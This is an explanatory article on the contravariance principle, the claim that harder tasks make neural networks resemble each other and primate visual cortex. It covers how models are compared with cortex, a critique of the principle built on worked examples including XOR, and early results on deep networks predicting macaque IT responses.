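# The contravariance principle: do harder tasks make neural networks resemble each other and the brain?

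## What is a task-optimized model of the brain, and how is it compared with cortex?

The contravariance principle is a hypothesis about artificial and biological neural networks. It holds that the harder a task is, the fewer networks can perform it, so any two that can are more likely to resemble each other inside. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins named the principle in a paper that circulated in 2021 and appeared in a journal in 2024. "Contravariant" means that one quantity shrinks as another grows. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) write in *Contravariance Theory* that the dispersion of the solutions falls as the strength of the constraint rises.

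Researchers trained artificial neural networks to name the objects in photographs, without using any data from brains, and found that activity inside the networks predicted the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. Networks that were better at naming objects also tended to be better at predicting neurons. The contravariance principle was proposed to explain these results. How much we can learn about the principle from them depends on what "predict" and "resemble" mean in practice.

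### The ventral visual stream

Primates rely on a chain of brain areas called the ventral visual stream to recognize objects. Signals from the eye reach the primary visual cortex (V1), then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). V1 neurons respond to short edges at a particular angle. According to *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, V4 contains neurons tuned to the curvature of an object's boundary, while IT neurons can combine information over a larger area and respond to more complex shapes. At the front of IT, some neurons respond to whole objects or faces, even when the object moves, changes size or turns.

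Most of the modelling work concerns one narrow ability, "core object recognition", which is recognising an object at a glance despite changes in its position, size, pose and background. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* reports that humans and macaques do this accurately even when they see the image for less than 100 milliseconds. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) argues that the brain does this through a largely feedforward cascade, in which signals run mostly in one direction, from V1 towards IT. This is convenient for modellers because feedforward networks are the simplest kind to build.

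Visual recognition is harder than it feels, because photographs of two different people can be nearly identical pixel by pixel, while two photographs of one person from different angles can have little in common. Somewhere between the eye and inferior temporal cortex (IT), the brain has to transform the signal so that the differences that matter for behaviour are easy to extract.

### What a deep network computes

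A deep network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a set of units. A unit multiplies each output of the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. It then passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If h is the list of outputs from the layer below, W the table of weights and b the list of constants, a ReLU layer computes z = Wh + b and outputs max(z, 0).

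Without the nonlinearity, a hundred layers could compute no more than one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

In convolutional networks, the type used in the early results on vision, each unit receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, and the same weights apply at every position in the image. Units in higher layers therefore depend on larger regions of the image, much as neurons in later visual areas do. The pattern of activity that an image evokes in a layer is called that layer's representation of the image, and neuroscientists use the same term for activity patterns in a brain area.

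### Training on the task and nothing else

A task-optimized model is a network that researchers train to perform a task and only afterwards compare with the brain. This method is called goal-driven modelling. The modeller chooses an architecture (the number of layers, their width and how they connect), an objective such as naming the object in a photograph, and a learning rule that adjusts the weights, usually gradient descent. The network guesses the label of each image, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error. Every weight then moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After millions of images, the modeller freezes the weights and compares the network with recordings of brain activity for the first time.

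The alternative to training a network on a task is to fit its weights directly to neural recordings. This had some success with shallow models of V1 but failed for higher visual areas. Multilayer networks fitted to V4 and IT data matched the responses to images used in the fit but predicted responses to new images poorly. A plausible reason is a shortage of data. By 2016 electrode arrays could record responses to perhaps 10,000 images, whereas a deep network has far more than 100,000 weights, and a rough rule of the time was to use ten training examples per weight. Training on a task such as object recognition could use millions of labelled photographs instead.

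The second reason to prefer the indirect route matters more for the contravariance principle. Fitting a network to neurons shows only that the network is flexible enough to resemble them. When a network trained without neural data also resembles neurons, something else must explain the resemblance, and the task is the obvious candidate. The early tests were fairly demanding in this respect, because the networks were trained on photographs of real objects and then compared with neural responses to computer-generated images of objects from entirely different categories.

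A network's architecture, as well as its task, could explain why it resembles cortex. Convolutional networks borrow their general plan from visual cortex, and Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that such networks often predict neurons well above chance before any training, though typically less well than afterwards. The method compares trained networks with mature cortex and makes no claim about how the brain learns. Infant monkeys do not learn from a million labelled photographs, and cortex probably does not run exact backpropagation.

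### Neural predictivity

The most common way to compare a model with the brain is neural predictivity, which measures how well a weighted sum of the model's units predicts recorded neural responses to images not used to fit the weights. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2025) uses a standard version from Brain-Score, a public collection of tests for models of the visual system.

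Electrodes recorded activity at 88 sites in V4 and 168 sites in IT while macaques viewed 2,560 images. The analyst runs the same images through the trained network and records the activity of every unit in one layer. This gives each recording site and each unit a list of 2,560 numbers, one per image.

The analyst then fits a separate regression for each site. The site's response to image x is r(x), and the responses of the model's units are m₁(x), m₂(x) and so on. The regression finds weights c₁, c₂, … that bring the sum c₁m₁(x) + c₂m₂(x) + … as close as possible to r(x) on 90% of the images (2,304). The analyst uses these weights to predict the site's responses to the other 256 images. The correlation between predicted and actual responses is the score for that split, and the analyst repeats the procedure ten times. Analysts commonly summarize a whole area by the median score over its sites.

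Only the held-out images test the model. A layer can easily have more units than there are training images, and then some weighted sum of the units will normally reproduce the training responses exactly, including their noise.

Model units are mapped to neurons with weighted sums because it is reasonable to expect two monkeys' brains to correspond in the same way. Their IT populations would carry the same information in different mixtures, so a neuron in one animal would be roughly a weighted sum of neurons in the other. Requiring an exact match for each neuron would be too strict, since even two monkeys aren't expected to meet that standard. A highly nonlinear mapping would be too loose, because it could perform much of the recognition itself, and the score would then reflect the mapping as much as the model.

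Two features of the procedure affect how far a score can be trusted. The first is that researchers must choose which model layer to compare with each brain area. Gokce and Schrimpf used the same recordings to choose the layer and to score it, which could inflate the results, but they found that their scores correlated almost perfectly with scores on recordings that Brain-Score keeps private. The second feature, which is harder to fix, is that the regression runs only from model to brain, so a layer's score drops little or not at all if the layer has many extra features that no neuron shares.

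Brain-Score has similar tests for earlier areas, using 315 texture images and recordings from 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2. It also has a behavioural test, which compares a model's mistakes with those of primates on 240 images. A model can score well on the behavioural test and poorly on the neural ones.

### The noise ceiling

A neuron responds somewhat differently each time the same image is shown, and no model can predict the random part of the response. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given this variability.

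To estimate the highest score a model could achieve, experimenters show each image many times, split the repeats into two halves, average each half and correlate the averages. Suppose the two halves of a site's data correlate at 0.6. Each half contains only half the trials, so this correlation understates the reliability of the full average. The Spearman-Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), corrects for that and gives 0.75. A perfect model would predict the site's true response, which correlates with the noisy full average at the square root of 0.75, about 0.87. A model with a raw score of 0.60 therefore reaches about 69% of the achievable maximum.

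The regression weights are noisy too, because the analyst estimates them from noisy data. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, therefore fit the mapping separately on each half of the trials, measure how well the two sets of predictions agree, and include this agreement in the correction. Papers also differ in whether they report the correlation or its square, the share of variance explained, so a correlation of 0.7 and an explained variance of 49% can be the same result.

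### RSA and CKA

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, uses no regression. The analyst measures the distance between the network's activity patterns for every pair of images, which for 2,560 images means about 3.3 million distances. The neural recordings give a second table of distances for the same pairs. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables, often a rank correlation. A high score means that pairs of images which evoke similar patterns in the network also evoke similar patterns in cortex. Rotating the network's patterns, which means replacing its units with certain mixtures of them, does not change the distances and so does not change the score. RSA therefore cannot show whether single units and single neurons have the same tuning. Doubling every response has no effect either, because it preserves the order of the distances. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity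 for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) adds that rotation has no effect only if it leaves the underlying measure of distance unchanged. Euclidean distance meets this condition, but the correlation between two patterns across units, which many studies use, does not, because a rotation can change the average that the correlation subtracts.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is a related measure from machine learning. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for comparing networks with one another. It uses dot products instead of distances. The analyst subtracts each unit's average over the images, then multiplies the response patterns for two images unit by unit and sums the products. If X and Y hold the centered responses of the two systems, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, linear CKA is ‖YᵀX‖²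 / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where the bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Both systems must receive the same images, but they can have different numbers of units, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes.

Like RSA with Euclidean distances, CKA is unaffected by rotation and overall scaling, but it changes if the representation is stretched in only one direction. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity. They prove that any measure unaffected by all invertible linear maps gives the same score to every full-rank representation with at least as many units as images, which makes it useless for wide layers. (Neural predictivity avoids this problem because it is tested on new images.) They also point out that separately trained networks tend to have the same large directions,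 so a measure that evens out the directions discards real information.

Duplicating units affects these approaches differently. If one unit in a layer responds to faces, adding 99 copies of it adds no information, and an ordinary least-squares regression makes the same predictions as before. But the distances and dot products used by RSA and CKA now depend mostly on faces, so their scores will generally change. Copying every unit the same number of times changes neither the predictions nor the scores.

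| Change to the model's layer | Neural predictivity (plain least squares) | RSA (Euclidean distance, ranks) | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate all units together | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Scale all responses equally | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Stretch one direction only | no effect | score changes | score changes |
| Duplicate some units | no effect | score changes | score changes |

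The first column describes an ideal case. When there are many units and few images, analysts penalise large weights or restrict the fit to a few leading directions, so stretching and duplication affect the results in that column too. As these differences would suggest, the measures sometimes disagree about which model is most like the brain.

### One animal as the standard for another

Correcting for noise does not settle how high a model should score, because brains differ between individuals. If every image were repeated endlessly, the noise would average out and the ceiling would be 1, but a second monkey's IT might still predict the first monkey's neurons at only, say, 0.8. To reach 1, a model would have to resemble the first monkey's IT more closely than the second monkey's IT does.

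In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) concluded that researchers should map models to brains by the same principles they use to map one brain to another. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) turns this into a procedure. Researchers find the strictest class of functions that still maps responses accurately between subjects, then use that class to map between model and animal in both directions. Mapping from animal to model addresses the extra model features that ordinary neural predictivity does not penalize.

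Feather and colleagues use the differences between animals as the standard a model must meet, in what they call the NeuroAI Turing Test. Researchers can choose any measure of difference, which they compute for every pair of animals and then for the model paired with each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. The full test also covers behaviour, but researchers can apply the neural part to a single brain area. Feather and colleagues report that current models already reach about 90% of the consistency between animals on the standard macaque IT recordings, but that the best models fall far short of it in the dorsomedial frontal cortex.

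The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds because electrodes sample only a tiny fraction of the neurons in IT. A small sample from one animal predicts another animal worse than the whole area would, which lowers the standard a model has to meet. Feather and colleagues accept that the measured consistency between animals is only a lower bound on the true consistency, and they suggest pooling neurons from several animals and checking whether consistency keeps rising as the sample grows. With only a handful of animals, a test may also fail to find a difference because it has too little data. Feather and colleagues treat a near-pass on the IT recordings mainly as a sign that the field needs more demanding data, and they cite the contravariance principle as a reason to expect that richer experiments will make wrong models easier to rule out.

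## What does the contravariance principle claim, and does the argument go through?

Cao and Yamins put forward the contravariance principle in reply to critics who grant that neural network models predict how neurons respond, but object that the models explain nothing because nobody can understand a system with so many weights. The usual contrast is V1, where a short formula describes many neurons fairly well. The formula defines a Gabor filter, a small patch of stripes that fades towards its edges, and anyone who knows the formula can work out what happens when the stripes tilt or narrow. Cao and Yamins see no good reason to expect a formula like that for the brain as a whole.

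They think another way to understand such systems is to ask what the systems have to do. Biologists explain the shape of a fin partly by the fact that few shapes let an animal swim well. If few arrangements of neurons let an animal recognise objects at a glance, the task helps explain why neurons in IT respond as they do. It would also explain why a network trained on the same task ends up with similar responses.

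The argument then depends on how many arrangements would work. Cao and Yamins picture a landscape in which each point is one setting of a network's weights and its height is the network's performance. If the landscape has a single peak, any system that performs well had to turn out roughly as it did. If it has many peaks far apart, the system we happen to observe is mostly an accident of history. The contravariance principle, named in the subtitle of the journal version, *Explanatory models in neuroscience, Part 2* (2024), is a rule for guessing which kind of landscape a task produces.

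### From harder tasks to fewer solutions

A task's solution set is the set of all networks of a given architecture that perform it to a given standard. Cao and Yamins call task A harder than task B if every solution to A can also solve B, which means that A's solution set lies inside B's and cannot be larger. They infer that a system will probably succeed at a hard task only if it has the right components in the right arrangement, and that any two systems that succeed will therefore share those components. They expect the similarity only in respects that matter for the task. For example, fins evolved in several separate lineages, and they are alike in the ways that help an animal swim but differ in other details.

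Cao and Yamins's example of a hard task is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where a network must assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. A network that only has to tell apart two simple geometric shapes on a plain grey background could succeed by almost any means, such as counting dark pixels or checking one spot for a corner. Far fewer networks can handle ImageNet. Since primates are also good at recognising objects, Cao and Yamins expect the ImageNet network to be easier to map onto the primate visual system. They admit it looks odd at first that giving the network a harder task would make the modeller's job easier.

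Cao and Yamins think object recognition is hard enough for the argument to work, partly because researchers tried many methods that failed before they found one that performed fairly well, and partly because evolution and computer vision reached similar solutions separately. The failures are decent evidence that solutions are rare among possible networks, but weaker evidence that the solutions resemble one another, because a small set of solutions can still include many different kinds. The similarity between the evolved and engineered solutions is what the principle is supposed to explain, so it gives little support to the principle's premise.

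### The no-miracles argument

Cao and Yamins also argue in the other direction, from a network's match with the brain to the importance of the task. They borrow the form of this argument from scientific realists, who hold that successful theories are at least roughly true, since it would otherwise be a miracle that their predictions work. Opponents answer that many successful theories of the past turned out to be false. Cao and Yamins reason, as the realists do, that if the task and the general architecture had nothing to do with how cortex works, it would be a wild coincidence for a network built around them to predict the responses of neurons it wasn't trained on.

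This kind of argument works only if the prediction is difficult. The model case, taken from the philosopher Ronald Giere, is the discovery of the structure of DNA. Watson and Crick's double helix predicted a particular pattern of spots on X-ray photographs, and a molecule with a very different structure would have been unlikely to produce that pattern. Let S be the hypothesis that network and cortex share important functional features, and let E be the successful prediction. Observing E multiplies the odds of S by P(E given S) / P(E given not S). If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.03, the odds rise thirtyfold, but if unrelated systems would succeed with probability 0.45, the odds only double.

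In the first version of their preprint, Cao and Yamins mention that the philosopher Colin Howson attacked this premise, questioning whether a realist is entitled to assume that false theories rarely succeed. They answer for the case of vision by listing failed attempts to predict neurons in the ventral visual stream. Modellers tried untrained networks, shallower networks, layers that correspond to the wrong brain area, neurons from other brain areas, and "ideal observers" that simply know the category of every object. All of them did significantly worse than the appropriate layer of a task-optimized model.

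Elber-Dorozko, in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, doubts that success is as improbable as the argument requires. Any process that performs a task will have something in common with the task's inputs and outputs. Brain activity will too, so many different computations should correlate with the same neurons. She cites Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscientific methods to a microprocessor running one of three video games. The methods picked out "Donkey Kong" transistors and "Space Invaders" transistors, although nobody designed the chip that way. She and Loewenstein also built a model of decision-making that contained no estimates of the value of each action, yet the usual analyses found such estimates in it.

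These examples undermine the view that a significant correlation proves a shared computation. They are a weaker objection to comparisons in which one model predicts much better than several serious rivals, and Elber-Dorozko accepts that comparisons between models are informative. But even a very good comparison establishes only that the network and the brain share something, which could be the architecture, the statistics of natural images, or the difficulty of the task. The result supports the contravariance principle only if the shared factor is the difficulty of the task.

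### Four evolutionary histories

No modeller controls the history that shaped the brain. To connect models with brains, Cao and Yamins match the three choices in goal-driven modelling with three facts about animals. The architecture corresponds to anatomy, the objective to whatever improved the animal's fitness, and the learning rule to evolution together with learning during life. They then describe four ways a task could have shaped a lineage.

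| Scenario | Designs that could meet the task | What evolution produced | Should a trained network resemble the brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | One, reachable by a single evolutionary path | That design | Yes |
| Convergent | Only designs similar to one another | Similar designs in distant lineages | Yes |
| Contingent | Several different designs | One of them, by historical accident | No reason to expect it |
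| Multiple | Several different designs | Several of them | No reason to expect it |

A biologist who looks only at living animals cannot easily tell whether a design was the only one possible or one of several that could have evolved, since only one is there to observe in either case. Cao and Yamins point out that a trait kept by many related species, which biologists usually take as a sign of strong selection, may persist for other reasons. A lineage with limited genetic resources or a rigid pattern of development may be stuck with one design even though the task would have allowed others. Cao and Yamins acknowledge that if the visual system evolved this way, a network trained on the same task could be excellent at it and still tell us little about the brain, and they add that random drift may account for much of evolutionary diversity. They assume strong selection for a stable way of life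 as a practical choice, because without such selection there may be no "why" to find.

Training a network helps here because it repeats the search from a different starting point. If the network arrives at a design like the animal's, that design is less likely to be an accident of the animal's history, though how much less depends on how independent the two searches were. Cao and Yamins stress that the best models came from computer vision researchers who wanted to win image-classification contests and knew hardly any neuroscience. In the same footnote, they concede that those researchers may have used models distantly derived from neuroscience. The models' general plan came from visual cortex, so the second search began near where the first had ended.

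### Hard tasks and small networks

The practical advice Cao and Yamins draw from the principle goes against a common habit in neuroscience. Experimenters often reduce a task to its simplest version, try to understand that version completely, and only then add complications. Cao and Yamins expect this to mislead, because a simple task may have many dissimilar solutions, and several wrong models will then fit the data equally well. They recommend starting with a challenging, natural task, both when choosing images to train the network and when choosing images to compare it with the brain. In their view, a network that scores lower on a harder task should still be a better model than one that scores higher on an easier task.

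Experimenters lose some control when they use natural photographs. The photographs vary in many ways at once, so it is harder to tell which feature a neuron is responding to. Cao and Yamins think this trade-off is worth weighing, and they still want experiments to be as carefully controlled as possible.

Cao and Yamins suggest that one way to keep the task simple is to shrink the network. They expect this to work best when the network is just large enough for its task. Recordings from fruit flies fit the idea, because a small and apparently near-optimal circuit supports the fly's simple but robust navigation. Despite her doubts, Elber-Dorozko also counts the fly's sense of direction among the cases where a model designed only to perform a task turned out to describe real neurons well. Cao and Yamins acknowledge that it is unknown whether anything learned from such a small circuit applies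 to large networks.

The advice about size affects what the principle means. A network larger than the task requires can contain two different solutions, or thousands of units that contribute nothing to the task. A set of photographs that tightly constrains a small network might therefore barely constrain a huge one. Yamins and Nayebi restate the principle for a fixed architecture size, and it is hard to see how the argument could work without that condition. Networks of different sizes have different weights to set, so the solution set of a small network does not lie inside that of a large one.

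### Fewer solutions can lie further apart

Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology and describe their strategy as a heuristic that will not work in every situation. They are right about the tautology. If calling task A "harder" than task B means that every solution to A also solves B, then A has no more solutions than B, by definition. But the argument also depends on A's solutions being more alike than B's, and that does not follow.

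Suppose we can place each solution on a line, with similar solutions close together, and that task B has five solutions at positions 0, 5, 5, 5 and 10. Of the ten pairs, three are 0 apart, six are 5 apart and one is 10 apart, so the mean distance is 40/10 = 4. If a harder task A keeps only the solutions at 0 and 10, the number of solutions drops from five to two, but the mean distance rises from 4 to 10.

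Set inclusion guarantees that the greatest distance between two solutions is no larger for A than for B, because any two solutions to A are also solutions to B. This constraint is weak because the claim that two solvers are more likely to be alike concerns typical pairs, and we may learn very little about those from the most distant pair.

If a harder task removes solutions more or less at random, the expected distance between those that remain does not change. A random pair from the five solutions has an expected distance of 4, the same as before, and the expected average distance within a random subset of any size from two upwards is also 4. Typical pairs become more alike only if the harder task removes the outlying solutions, or whole clusters of them, more often than the ones in the middle.

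A second small example shows what kind of demand does that. Systems in this example have two features, each either present or absent, and all four combinations solve the easy task. Two systems drawn at random then differ in one feature on average. A harder task that requires the first feature leaves two combinations, and the average difference falls to half a feature. A different harder task requires the two features to match, either both present or both absent. That also leaves two combinations, but two random systems agree completely half the time and differ in both features the other half, so the average difference is still one. Both harder tasks halve the number of solutions, but only the first makes the remaining systems more alike on average.

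Cao and Yamins clearly mean the first kind of demand when they write of the right components in the right arrangement, and it may well be the usual kind. If recognising an object from any angle requires a network to build certain features, then each additional requirement fixes something that could vary before, and the solutions become more similar. But researchers have to find out by experiment whether real tasks work this way.

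The word "likely" raises a further difficulty, because a solution set doesn't specify how probable each solution is. Training does not pick evenly among the networks that would work. In the example with five solutions, gradient descent might nearly always end at position 5, so networks trained on the easy task would be almost identical. Networks trained on a harder task that rules out position 5 would then differ more. Training on a hard task could also always find the same solution even when many are possible. Two trained networks may therefore resemble each other mainly because of the learning rule rather than the task.

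Cao and Yamins define dispersion as how large and variable the set of successful parameter settings can be. This combines two quantities that can move in opposite directions, as the example on the line shows. Parameters are also hard to compare, because networks with very different weights can compute the same outputs. In a ReLU network, for example, one can double all the weights and the constant that feed into a unit and halve the weights that lead out of it without changing the network's outputs. Whether one compares weights or activity can also change the result. In the Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, harder tasks made the activity of networks with feedback connections more similar and their weights less similar.

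### Most tasks cannot be ranked

Cao and Yamins's definition of "harder" does not rank most pairs of tasks that nobody designed to be compared, even if one task needs far more data or a far larger network. For example, neither object recognition nor speech transcription is harder than the other in their sense, because learning one does not enable a network to do the other. Similarly, memorising random labels for a million photographs would be very demanding, but a network that had done so would not thereby be able to name what the photographs show.

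Even ImageNet and the two shapes do not quite fit the definition. An ImageNet network outputs one of 1,000 labels, which may not include "the left-hand shape", so it would need a new output with weights adjusted for the second task. If the definition allows that, the relation becomes plausible, but it must hold for every network that solves ImageNet. It would fail if even one such network relied so heavily on texture and colour that it could not tell two plain shapes apart.

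The ranking is certain in some cases. Any network that names at least 90% of a set of photographs correctly also names at least 70% correctly, so a higher standard on the same task counts as harder. Adding images also counts as making the task harder, provided that the network must succeed on every one, as does combining the task with a second one. A modeller who keeps the architecture fixed and changes the task in one of these ways can be sure that the solution set will shrink or stay the same.

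Yamins and Nayebi accept that the original account of difficulty and of the size of the solution set was "not mathematically specific". They later replace it with a count of the nonlinear units that a layer must use to solve a task. Every task has such a count for a given architecture, so in principle any two tasks can be compared.

### A small case in full

For a very small task, we can write down every solution and see what happens when the task becomes harder. We use XOR, in which two inputs are each 0 or 1 and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network has two hidden units between the inputs and the output. Each is a threshold unit, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

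A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, it would need w₁ > t and w₂ > t to turn on for either input alone, and t ≥ 0 to stay off when both inputs are 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so it would wrongly turn on when both inputs are 1. The hidden units therefore have to do part of the computation, which they can do in two ways.

One way uses an OR unit, which is on when at least one input is on (x₁ + x₂ > 0.5), and a NAND unit, which is on unless both inputs are on (−x₁ − x₂ > −1.5). The output unit turns on when both hidden units are on. The other way uses a "first only" unit (x₁ − x₂ > 0.5) and a "second only" unit (x₂ − x₁ > 0.5), and the output unit turns on when either is on.

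| Inputs | XOR | OR, NAND | First only, second only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

There are no other solutions, apart from those made by swapping the two hidden units or reversing what "on" means. The output is also a threshold unit, so it can be on either only when both hidden units are on or whenever at least one is. If it needs both, each hidden unit must be on for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the only useful threshold units that do this are OR and NAND. If it needs only one, neither hidden unit can be on for (0, 0) or (1, 1), which leaves "first only" and "second only".

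The two networks behave identically, but their hidden layers have little in common. No affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns one layer into the other, and neither does any other kind of map. The OR and NAND layer responds identically to the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), so nothing computed from it could recover the difference between them, which the "first only" and "second only" layer preserves. That layer responds identically to (0, 0) and (1, 1), which the OR and NAND layer distinguishes.

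The task becomes harder if the network must also compute AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, using another threshold unit that reads the same hidden layer. The network with OR and NAND can do this because AND is NAND reversed. The other network cannot, because its hidden layer is in the same state for 1, 1 as for 0, 0. Only one of the two original solutions survives, and any two networks that succeed now have matching hidden layers, up to the trivial changes. This is the effect Cao and Yamins describe with the contravariance principle.

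Suppose instead that the extra output is "first only". The network that already has a "first only" unit succeeds, and the one with OR and NAND fails because it treats 1, 0 and 0, 1 alike. This leaves only the solution that AND ruled out. If two laboratories each train a network on XOR plus one extra output, and one chooses AND while the other chooses "first only", their networks are certain to differ. If both had trained on XOR alone, and training found each solution half the time, their networks would have matched half the time. Making both tasks harder therefore reduced the agreement between the networks.

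Requiring both extra outputs leaves no solution with two hidden units, since each requirement removes one of the only two candidates. A third hidden unit makes a solution possible again. The three units could be "first only", "second only" and AND, or OR, NAND and "first only". An affine map links these two layers, even though most of their individual units differ. This is little evidence of convergence, because with three units and only four possible inputs, an affine map can match any two such layers in which the four responses do not lie in one plane. A match across thousands of images with a limited number of units would be much stronger evidence.

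A network this small supports only limited conclusions, but networks without threshold units can also behave alike while representing things differently. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves this for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity between them.

### The animal's task and the network's task

The laboratories in the XOR example know which tasks they chose, but modellers studying an animal have to guess which task evolution selected for. Cao and Yamins set two conditions for a good guess. Success at the modeller's task should go with success at the evolutionary task, and the evolutionary task should have been constraining enough to force different lineages towards similar solutions. They also admit that it is a simplification to treat humans, macaques, mice and networks as sharing a single task, since every species has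 its own way of life.

Elber-Dorozko argues that modellers often guess badly, because many abilities did not come from an optimizing process of their own. People can play chess, but human brains did not evolve for it, so it would be astonishing if they worked like a program designed only for chess. In an example that bears more directly on difficulty, she says that a network trained only to tell zebras from tigers might label anything black and white a zebra. People do not use that shortcut, because they also have to tell zebras from chessboards and pedestrian crossings. Cao and Yamins could accept this example and reply that the task is too narrow, and that a harder one that included chessboards would remove the bad solution.

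Swimming is a more troublesome example for them. A search for the best body for moving through water would end up with something like a fish. Demanding faster and more efficient swimming would make the result more fishlike and less like a human swimmer, whose body also has to walk on land. A harder task of the wrong kind leads away from the target, just as the "first only" output leads away from OR and NAND. The modeller needs the particular combination of demands that shaped the animal.

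The same worry applies to object recognition. Elber-Dorozko notes that one well-known test comparing a network with monkey neurons used objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, so that the network could not rely on the background. Animals did not evolve to do exactly this task, and she suggests that natural vision may be better described as actively extracting useful information from moving scenes, where objects appear in familiar places. Cao and Yamins would say that the test captures enough of the natural task, and they take accurate predictions on a hard problem as a sign that the two tasks are similar.

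That reply is reasonable as a way of building models, but it makes the principle hard to refute. If a network that excels at a hard task fails to resemble cortex, a defender can say that the task was the wrong one, that the network was too large, or that the animal's history was contingent. These excuses are harder to make when researchers compare networks with each other because, as Cao and Yamins observe, they have full access to how a model was optimized and can check whether a given constraint produces a given result.

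## Did better object recognition bring the first deep networks closer to cortex?

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) compared thousands of networks with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. The networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the responses of neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. This was the main result Cao and Yamins wanted to explain when they proposed the contravariance principle in 2021.

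A classifier that takes weighted sums of IT responses can recognise objects about as well as people can. If weighted sums of a network's units reproduced those responses perfectly, a classifier could do just as well with the network. But a network could easily have recognised objects well without resembling IT, by using a method that has nothing in common with it.

### Nearly six thousand small networks

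The experimenters showed two macaques 5,760 computer-generated images of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. They placed each object on a randomly chosen natural scene, so the background did not indicate the category, and varied the object's position, size and orientation. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds. They recorded from electrodes at 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4, counting the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

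Yamins and colleagues then built convolutional networks with one to three layers. Each network had 57 settings, including the number of layers, the size of the patch each unit received input from, and the threshold for a unit to become active. The weights were random numbers, and the settings controlled only their range. No network learned its weights from examples, so "optimising" a network meant searching for better settings. To measure accuracy, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each network's final layer. They also fitted the usual regression from that layer to each IT site.

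Yamins and colleagues drew 2,016 networks at random and found a correlation of 0.55 between the networks' accuracy and how well they predicted neural responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. A search for settings that improved accuracy produced another 2,043 networks, with a correlation of 0.78. A separate search for settings that improved the fit to IT produced 1,876 networks, with a correlation of 0.80.

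The accuracy search used no neural data, yet its best networks predicted IT as well as the networks that the other search had selected for their fit to IT. Selecting for that fit did not produce equally good recognisers. These results support goal-driven modelling better than the correlations do. Accuracy accounts for about 30% of the variation in IT predictivity at a correlation of 0.55 and about 61% at 0.78, but some of that increase could reflect a wider spread of accuracies.

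The networks also differed in settings such as the number of layers, patch size and thresholds, any of which could have improved both recognition and the match with IT. Yamins and colleagues checked the settings one at a time and found that none correlated with IT predictivity nearly as strongly as accuracy did. This makes it unlikely that one simple property, such as how much of the image the top units respond to, explains the result, though a combination of settings still could. To isolate the effect of the task, the researchers would have had to change the task while keeping the design fixed.

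### A network that matches IT at recognition

Networks with so few layers tend to perform poorly when objects vary a lot in position and pose, so Yamins and colleagues next searched among deeper networks and combinations of them. Their procedure, hierarchical modular optimization (HMO), resembles boosting, a technique in which each new component concentrates on the examples that earlier components got wrong. They ran the search on images whose object categories, backgrounds and lighting differed from those of the test images. The search produced a four-layer network, the HMO model. On the test images, a classifier trained on the model's top layer recognised objects as well as one trained on the IT recordings.

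The top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model and equivalent to a noise-corrected correlation of about 0.70. The layer below it explained 51.7% of the variance in V4. Yamins and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and IT predictivity across a group that combined networks from the HMO search with older models.

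The model still left about half of the explainable variance at individual IT sites unexplained. It did better when the researchers used its predictions to build a table of distances between images, as in RSA. This table matched the one built from the IT recordings almost as well as two halves of the recordings matched each other, even for categories not used to fit the regression. Yamins and colleagues suggest that much of the variance the model misses may not matter for recognising objects.

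### Where other models failed

The older models included raw pixels, a standard set of hand-designed computer-vision features called SIFT, a model of V1 built from Gabor filters, and a model of V2 that combined such filters. They also included HMAX, a layered model based on what neuroscientists knew about visual cortex. The researchers trained HMAX on the test images themselves, which gave it an advantage. When the objects varied a lot, it still recognised them less well than a classifier trained on the V4 recordings, and it predicted IT no better than the V2 model did.

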